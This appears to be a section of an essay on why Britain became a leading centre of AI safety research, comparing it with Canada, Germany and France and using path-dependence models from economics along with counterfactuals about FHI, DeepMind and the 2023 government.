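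The French government had a chance to lead when it hosted the February 2025 summit, which it named the AI Action Summit. The summit's five themes included the future of work, innovation and culture, and AI in the public interest. Safety came mostly under "trust in AI". Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, nearly all of it private, and promised that Europe would simplify its rules. France's leaders took this approach because they thought that Europe was falling behind, and that the earlier summits had focused too much on remote dangers and too little on countries without an AI industry. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain and America declined to sign the final declaration. Britain complained that it was vague about global governance and did not address national security enough.

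The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, which many people in AI safety regard as the moment when governments lost interest, came too late to explain why France had no cluster by 2022. It is better evidence of what a government does when few people around it work on catastrophic risk. Even that is uncertain, because Britain had plenty of such people and still renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month.

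France now has a national institute, INESIA (the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI), which the government announced ten days before the summit. It coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal status. AISI, by contrast, could hire people from frontier labs in its own name.

The independent organisations in Paris are also young. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) opened in 2024 and grew out of a student movement that ran short, intensive courses in AI safety. Britain's training programmes had started in much the same way about ten years earlier. CeSIA teaches, advises on policy and does some technical research. In September 2025 it helped organise an appeal at the United Nations for international "red lines", things no AI system should be allowed to do. SaferAI, another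 Paris group, rates how well AI companies manage their risks.

### The five causes in four countries

| Proposed cause | Britain | Canada | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who founded institutions | FHI, 2005; effective altruism, 2009–2011 | None comparable | Effective altruists in Berlin; research group left in 2019 | None comparable |
| Donors to a dedicated safety organisation | Martin, 2005; Open Philanthropy, 2017 | LawZero's donors, 2025 (Mila's professors had grants from 2017) | Small sums before 2019 | Small sums, mostly since 2023 |
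| Leading AI lab with worried leaders | DeepMind, 2010 | Mila, but worried only from 2023 | No frontier lab | Meta, 2015, and Mistral, 2023, without worried leaders |
| English and ties to Berkeley | Both, from 2005 or earlier | English; few ties before 2015 | Some ties through effective altruism | Few ties |
| Receptive government | Taskforce and AISI, 2023 | Safety institute, 2024; LawZero grant, 2026 | LawZero grant, 2026 | INESIA, 2025 |

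The comparison most weakens the explanation that Britain benefited from speaking English, since Canada is largely English-speaking and still produced very little AI safety research for seventeen years after FHI opened. It is more consistent with the explanation based on personal ties to Berkeley.

The table also supports the view that the worries of DeepMind's founders mattered more than the company's technical excellence, because no other country listed had a leading lab whose founders had similar worries.

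Germany's experience suggests that effective altruism alone was not enough to create a comparable centre. The Berlin foundation had the right ideas, capable researchers and a talent for raising money, but its staff decided that they would do better near Oxford. Germany's effective altruists never had anything like FHI, an institute inside a famous university that could offer academic posts. The German case therefore supports explaining Oxford's role by its institutions more than by its arguments.

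Government action is harder to judge as an explanation, because all four governments have now acted on AI safety and Britain differs only in having done so first and on the largest scale. A lead of one or two years could have mattered, since Apollo and others were choosing where to settle at that time. But Conjecture and the Center on Long-Term Risk had already chosen London when British ministers were still paying little attention to the subject.

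Four countries are too few to isolate a single cause, since five causes that a country either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways. Only Britain had all five, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of Bostrom's institute, its funding and DeepMind. The countries are also not independent cases, because Britain's success contributed to Germany's failure. Berlin lost its research group because London already had a cluster. Without that cluster, the group might have stayed and others might have joined it.

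Germany produced less work on catastrophic risk, but it may not have lagged in AI safety research more broadly. By ETO's definition, it published slightly more safety articles than Britain from 2019 to 2024, though they averaged about 32 citations each, against 38 for British articles and 40 for Canadian ones. Engineers at Bosch who make a car's vision system more reliable are doing useful safety work, and they had no reason to move to London for it.

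The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), offers a rough comparison on that narrower subject. Of its 33 named writers besides the chair, eleven belong to British organisations, eleven to American ones, and two each to Canadian, German and French ones. The comparison is rough because AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, which may have helped British candidates, and because such a report needs writers who know policy as well as the technology. But the chair is Canadian, and the report still has more than five times as many writers from British organisations as from Canadian ones.

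## Whether the outcome depended on a few individuals

A handful of people made the decisions that put FHI and DeepMind in Britain. Martin gave his money to Oxford, Bostrom asked for a share of it, and Hassabis started a company in his home city and refused to move it. If one of them had chosen differently, the second centre might have developed in another country. But Britain may also have had lasting advantages, such as its universities, that would have produced a similar result with other founders. Economists have long argued about whether industries and cities owe their locations to early accidents or to permanent advantages, and their models help clarify what evidence would support each explanation.

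### How a small start can fix a location

Much of the theory comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who studied increasing returns, where getting ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. In *Increasing Returns*, Arthur contrasts this with hydroelectric power in Norway. The country has only so many good sites for dams, so each new dam costs more than the last, and hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil. A research centre can have increasing returns. Someone who moves to a city with ten AI safety organisations can change jobs without moving house and easily find collaborators, and her arrival makes the city slightly more attractive to the next person.

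The simplest model of this process is the Pólya urn, which *History Matters* explains with coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The colours can stand for cities. Suppose London and Toronto each start with one safety organisation, and each new organisation chooses a city with a probability equal to that city's current share of organisations. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. If it chooses London, London has two of the three organisations, so the next newcomer goes there with probability 2/3. In general, if *k* of the first *r* newcomers chose London, the next one does so with probability (*k* + 1)/(*r* + 2).

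At the start, every long-run split is equally likely, so London is as likely to end up with about 90% of the organisations as with about 50%. The first two newcomers change the odds a great deal:

| First two newcomers | Probability | London's expected long-run share | Chance of a London majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose London | 1/3 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| One chooses each city | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
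| Both choose Toronto | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

If both choose London, it has three of the four organisations. The next newcomer then goes there with probability 3/4, so London's expected share remains 3/4 in the long run. If London's final share will be *x*, the first two newcomers both choose it with probability *x*². Since all values of *x* were equally likely beforehand, seeing both choose London makes each value likely in proportion to *x*². The chance that London's final share is below *x* is therefore *x*³. For a share of one half this is 1/8, which leaves a 7/8 chance of a majority.

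The same luck matters far less later. If each city already has 50 organisations and the next two both choose London, London's expected share rises only from 50% to 51%.

Early choices matter less when a city has a lasting advantage. Suppose London's universities give each newcomer a 60% chance of choosing it, whatever the others have done. Even if the first two go to Toronto and leave London with one organisation out of four, London would have, on average, about 59 by the time there are 100. In the urn, it would average only 25.

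Real organisations care about both the place and the neighbours, and *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (Arthur, 1989) models both. In the model, firms with different needs arrive in random order. If every extra neighbour makes a region more attractive, without limit, one region eventually takes the whole industry. Which region does so depends on the regions' own merits and on which firms happened to arrive first. If the benefit of extra neighbours eventually stops growing, one region may still take the whole industry, but several may also share it.

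In AI safety, the benefit of being near other organisations seems to have a limit. The tenth organisation in a city probably matters much more to a newcomer than the hundredth, and visas and families keep many people out of California however many colleagues they would have there. London has therefore been able to grow alongside a larger centre. But the field is only about twenty years old, so it may not have had time to concentrate in one place.

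The urn model also assumes that a city's chance of attracting a newcomer is exactly proportional to its size. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) studies urns without this restriction. If a city three times as large were nine times as likely to attract the next organisation, for example, a small early lead would usually grow into almost complete dominance. Nobody has measured how strongly AI safety organisations follow one another, so the figures of 3/4 and 7/8 illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for London.

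### Star scientists and bombed cities

Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer studied whether individual scientists influenced where American biotechnology firms started. NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* defines their "stars" as scientists who had recorded more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries by 1990, or had written at least 20 articles reporting such discoveries. The researchers identified 327 stars worldwide, traced where each one worked from article to article, and collected data on American universities and biotechnology firms.

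They found that the number of stars actively publishing in an area was one of the best predictors of where and when firms started there. Great universities tended to have more stars, but the stars had an effect beyond that of the universities. For Britain, this supports giving Bostrom and Legg some of the credit that might otherwise go to Oxford and UCL.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Many of the firms already existed by 1990, so a successful firm could have helped make its scientists into stars. The stars also had laboratory skills that were hard to learn without working beside them, which gave firms a strong reason to locate nearby. Anyone could read Bostrom's arguments online, however, so he needed an institute to attract people to Oxford with jobs and colleagues.

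The American bombing of Japan provides strong evidence for lasting advantages. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein studied 303 Japanese cities and found that those that shrank most during the war tended to grow fastest afterwards. The typical city was back to its former relative size within about 15 years, or 20 after allowing for its prewar growth. If city sizes were the result of accumulated luck, a city that lost much of its population should have stayed smaller than its old rivals.

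Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier trend. Reconstruction money explains little of the recovery. In the four worst-damaged cities, it added less than one percentage point to population growth between 1947 and 1960, when the cities grew by 55% to 96%. Davis and Weinstein concluded that permanent features such as rivers, coasts and plains mostly determine which places are large, while increasing returns affect how concentrated the population becomes.

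Expectations can also help explain a city's recovery. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses data on individual blocks in Hiroshima and finds that the destroyed centre was the city's main hub again within five years. The measured advantages of its location did not account for this. People may have returned partly because they expected everyone else to. If so, an early lead can survive a disaster without a geographic advantage.

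Findings about cities may also be a poor guide to industries. *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* (Lin and Rauch, 2020) reviewed nearly twenty years of studies and found that temporary shocks rarely change the relative sizes of whole cities for good. Evidence that history matters is more common for particular industries. Germany's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt when the country was divided, and it stayed in Frankfurt after reunification. The American Civil War cut off Britain's supply of cotton for a few years, and cotton towns were still doing worse than other textile towns long afterwards.

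AI safety research, like an air hub but unlike many cities, does not need a river or harbour, and in 2010 the entire field would have fitted in one lecture theatre. Early accidents could therefore have had a large effect on where it settled. But a small research organisation is cheaper to move than an airport. It can leave when its lease ends, as the Effective Altruism Foundation did when it moved from Berlin to London.

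### Whether FHI and DeepMind had a common cause

In the urn model, the second newcomer is more likely to choose London because the first one did. DeepMind does not fit this pattern, since Hassabis's reasons for choosing London had nothing to do with FHI. The two organisations also had different donors and recruited from different professions. If they arose independently, either Britain was lucky twice or it had some advantage that helped both.

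The most obvious link between the two organisations is the international community of people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence. Bostrom, Legg and Hassabis all had ties to it, which helps explain why both organisations took superintelligence seriously so early. But most of the community's best-known members were in America, so it does not explain why the organisations were in Britain.

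British universities are a more likely common cause. Bostrom came from Sweden and Legg from New Zealand, and both were in England because a university had given them a research post. As a Swede, Bostrom needed no visa, since Britain was then in the European Union. Oxford's practical ethics centre and UCL's Gatsby unit were both unusually welcoming to people who worked across disciplines. American universities also hired talented foreigners with odd interests, though, so this advantage made Britain a likely home for such people but not the only one.

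Two organisations are too few to settle the matter. If five countries were equally likely to get each one, the chance that both would end up in the same country would be 20%. If one country had a real advantage and a 50% chance of getting each organisation, while the other four had 12.5% each, the chance would be 31%. That is only about one and a half times as high, so finding both in the same country is weak evidence about whether any country had a real advantage.

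After they were founded, the two organisations certainly influenced each other. Hassabis visited FHI in the mid-2010s, according to Ough, and by then researchers were writing papers together and moving from Oxford to London. Increasing returns therefore explain how the cluster grew after about 2014 better than they explain why its first two important organisations were both in Britain.

### Where FHI's people went

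FHI's employment rules helped spread its staff to other organisations. Oxford found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone with a permanent post, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended them only for people who suited it. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired. Most of the others had to find work elsewhere after a few years, at a time when few people had any experience of AI safety. FHI also liked to hand over a subject once others could continue the work. If FHI had kept its staff for life, it might have produced more research but fewer new organisations.

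Some staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started or built up other British institutions, including Cambridge's risk centre and GovAI. Others went to frontier labs. Jan Leike worked at FHI and then DeepMind, but California got most of the benefit of his training at FHI. He became head of alignment at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which most large models now use. He is now at Anthropic.

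Sandberg includes a photograph of nine people at the 2017 launch of the governance programme. Some of the most important people in it stayed in Britain, including Allan Dafoe, who led the programme and later joined DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel, who became director of GovAI. Others left, including Baobao Zhang, who took a university post in New York State, and Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon. This is a small sample, and no one has published a full list of FHI's former staff with their later employers, so the overall proportion who stayed is unknown.

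Jade Leung is the best example of FHI's contribution to the government period. She came from New Zealand and wrote an Oxford doctorate on who would govern AI. At FHI she worked on questions such as how to share the profits if one company's AI became enormously valuable. In 2021 she co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, with Toby Ord and nine others. A minister praised it in a speech. She also worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the British government.

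The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with a leading part in setting up the AI Security Institute (AISI) and building its technical research. She became its chief technology officer and advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she announced she would step back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons, become AISI's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

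Leung's career connects nearly all the causes in this history. FHI, a philosopher's institute, gave her a job in a programme that an American donor helped to start. She then gained experience at a frontier lab, and a receptive government put it to use. But her career is exceptional, and a few such successes can make an institution look more influential than it was. She might have found another way into the field without FHI, and AISI hired many of its technical staff from companies. The safer conclusion is that FHI gave people like her a place to start in Britain when hardly anyone else was hiring them.

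### If Martin had not funded Bostrom

Oxford could easily have spent all of Martin's gift on other institutes, since the James Martin School had many other subjects to choose from. Bostrom's fellowship at Oxford was temporary, and he had previously taught at Yale. Without an institute to run, he might well have returned to America, where Yudkowsky's organisation already shared his concerns.

Without FHI in Oxford, other British organisations would have developed differently too. Dafoe moved to Oxford because FHI was there, so GovAI would probably have started at Yale or not at all. Ord and MacAskill could still have founded their charities, which at first focused mainly on global poverty. But they would have had less contact with people who studied existential risk, and effective altruists might have taken up the subject later and looked to Berkeley for guidance.

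Bostrom's history is a reason to think some of this would have happened anyway. He was writing about existential risk by 2001 and didn't need an institute to continue. He might have written a book like *Superintelligence* in an ordinary university post, perhaps a few years later. Tallinn was looking for people to fund by 2011, and Musk by 2015. If Bostrom had still been in Oxford when they started giving, he could have opened his institute with their money instead of Martin's.

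Those donors would have arrived six to ten years late, and under the urn model such a delay could matter. In 2005 FHI was one of only two or three organisations of its kind in the world. By 2015 there were several, mostly in America. Without Martin's money, Britain would most likely have entered the growth period with DeepMind's handful of safety researchers, some charities in Oxford and perhaps a small institute in Cambridge. That might still have been more than any country outside the United States had, but it would hardly have been enough to make newcomers move to Britain.

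### If Hassabis had moved to California

DeepMind had two obvious chances to move. The first came in 2010, when Peter Thiel provided most of its early money. Hassabis has said that Thiel doubted whether a large technology company could succeed outside Silicon Valley and that the founders had to persuade him. The second came in 2014, when Google bought the company. With a different investor or a less determined founder, DeepMind could easily have ended up in California.

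Moving DeepMind to America would have done more damage in 2010 than in 2014. In 2010 it was three founders working in an attic, so it would have hired its entire staff in America. By 2014 many of its employees had settled in London, and some would have refused to leave. Google might have kept an office there for them, but its later offices in Paris and Zurich did not make either city a centre of safety research.

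Either move would have left Britain very weak in technical research during the growth period. In the government period, AISI would have had fewer experienced people nearby to hire, and MATS and LISA would have had one less reason to choose London.

Without DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge would still have kept most of their philosophers and policy researchers, so Britain could still have ranked second. Before 2023 no city in Canada, Germany or France had even a modest cluster of safety organisations, so Britain could have stayed ahead of those countries with a small one. Washington would have been a closer rival, because Britain would have specialised in the same kind of work. Hassabis's decision therefore affected the size and character of the British cluster more than its rank.

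### If someone else had been prime minister in 2023

Rishi Sunak lost the Conservative leadership contest to Liz Truss in September 2022 and became prime minister that October only because her government collapsed. OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks later. If Truss had stayed in office, or if Boris Johnson had returned, as he considered doing, a different prime minister would have received the warnings about advanced AI.

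Several facts suggest that almost any successor would have done something about AI safety. The warnings came from companies and scientists who were also talking to other governments, and the United States set up its own institute at the same time as Britain. Sunak's advisers had their own contacts in the AI companies. According to Ough, Johnson quoted Ord's book about existential risk in a 2021 speech to the United Nations.

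Johnson's record is also a reason for doubt. The speech was mainly about climate change, and his earlier United Nations speech on AI had not quickly led to any policy. France and Germany had the same public evidence in 2023 but spent that autumn opposing binding rules for general AI models. A prime minister with less interest in technology could have kept to the March white paper and set up only a small advisory unit.

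Sunak's main contribution was probably the scale and speed of what followed. Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham kept the institute he had founded, but keeping a well-known institute is easier than creating one. If Labour had won an early election in 2022, it might have faced its first budget problems before anyone had set aside £100 million for AI safety.

Another prime minister would have made little difference to Britain's rank, because most of the cluster was already in place. Apollo Research wanted to advise governments on testing, so it might have gone elsewhere, but the jobs at AISI would have been a larger loss.

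### What remained after FHI closed

Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, and most of what it had started carried on. GovAI was already independent. The Cambridge centre had its own staff and funding, and AISI had been hiring for months. Ord found a post in AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company trying to build safe AI.

The field's recovery after the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed looks like that of a bombed Japanese city, but it is much weaker evidence of lasting advantages, because FHI's staff were free to work elsewhere. FHI had also been losing staff since the hiring freeze of 2020, and by June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size, so new organisations had four years to hire the people who left.

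The urn model predicts that the cluster would survive too. If London has 75 of 100 organisations and one closes, its share falls only from 75% to 74.7%. If it has three of four and one closes, its share falls to 67%, and the next organisation is noticeably less likely to choose London. The closure is therefore not evidence of whether early luck or permanent advantages put the cluster in Britain, because both theories predict that a mature cluster can lose one member without much harm.

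If FHI had closed in 2008, when Martin's first three years of funding ran out, the effect would have been far more informative. There was no GovAI or Cambridge centre to employ the staff, no DeepMind, and no effective altruism movement in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom would have had little reason to stay in the same city. The School renewed its support, so this was never tested, but the lack of alternatives makes it likely that Britain depended heavily on FHI then.

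When FHI closed in 2024, researchers lost a place where they could work on subjects as remote as the physical limits of civilisation and the moral status of digital minds, often before anyone else would pay for such work. Ough reports that Ord said at a farewell that there might never be another organisation like it. Sandberg joined a new centre for long-term research in Sweden. Senior staff had tried to save the institute by moving it to another department or out of the university, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name.

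AI safety research in Britain now depends less on any one researcher or founder than it did in 2008. When Leung gave up her full-time posts in 2026, AISI still had other directors and a large technical staff. The field may be more exposed to a change in priorities at its biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, which has supported GovAI, LISA and the AI governance initiative at Oxford. Such a change could weaken several British organisations at once.
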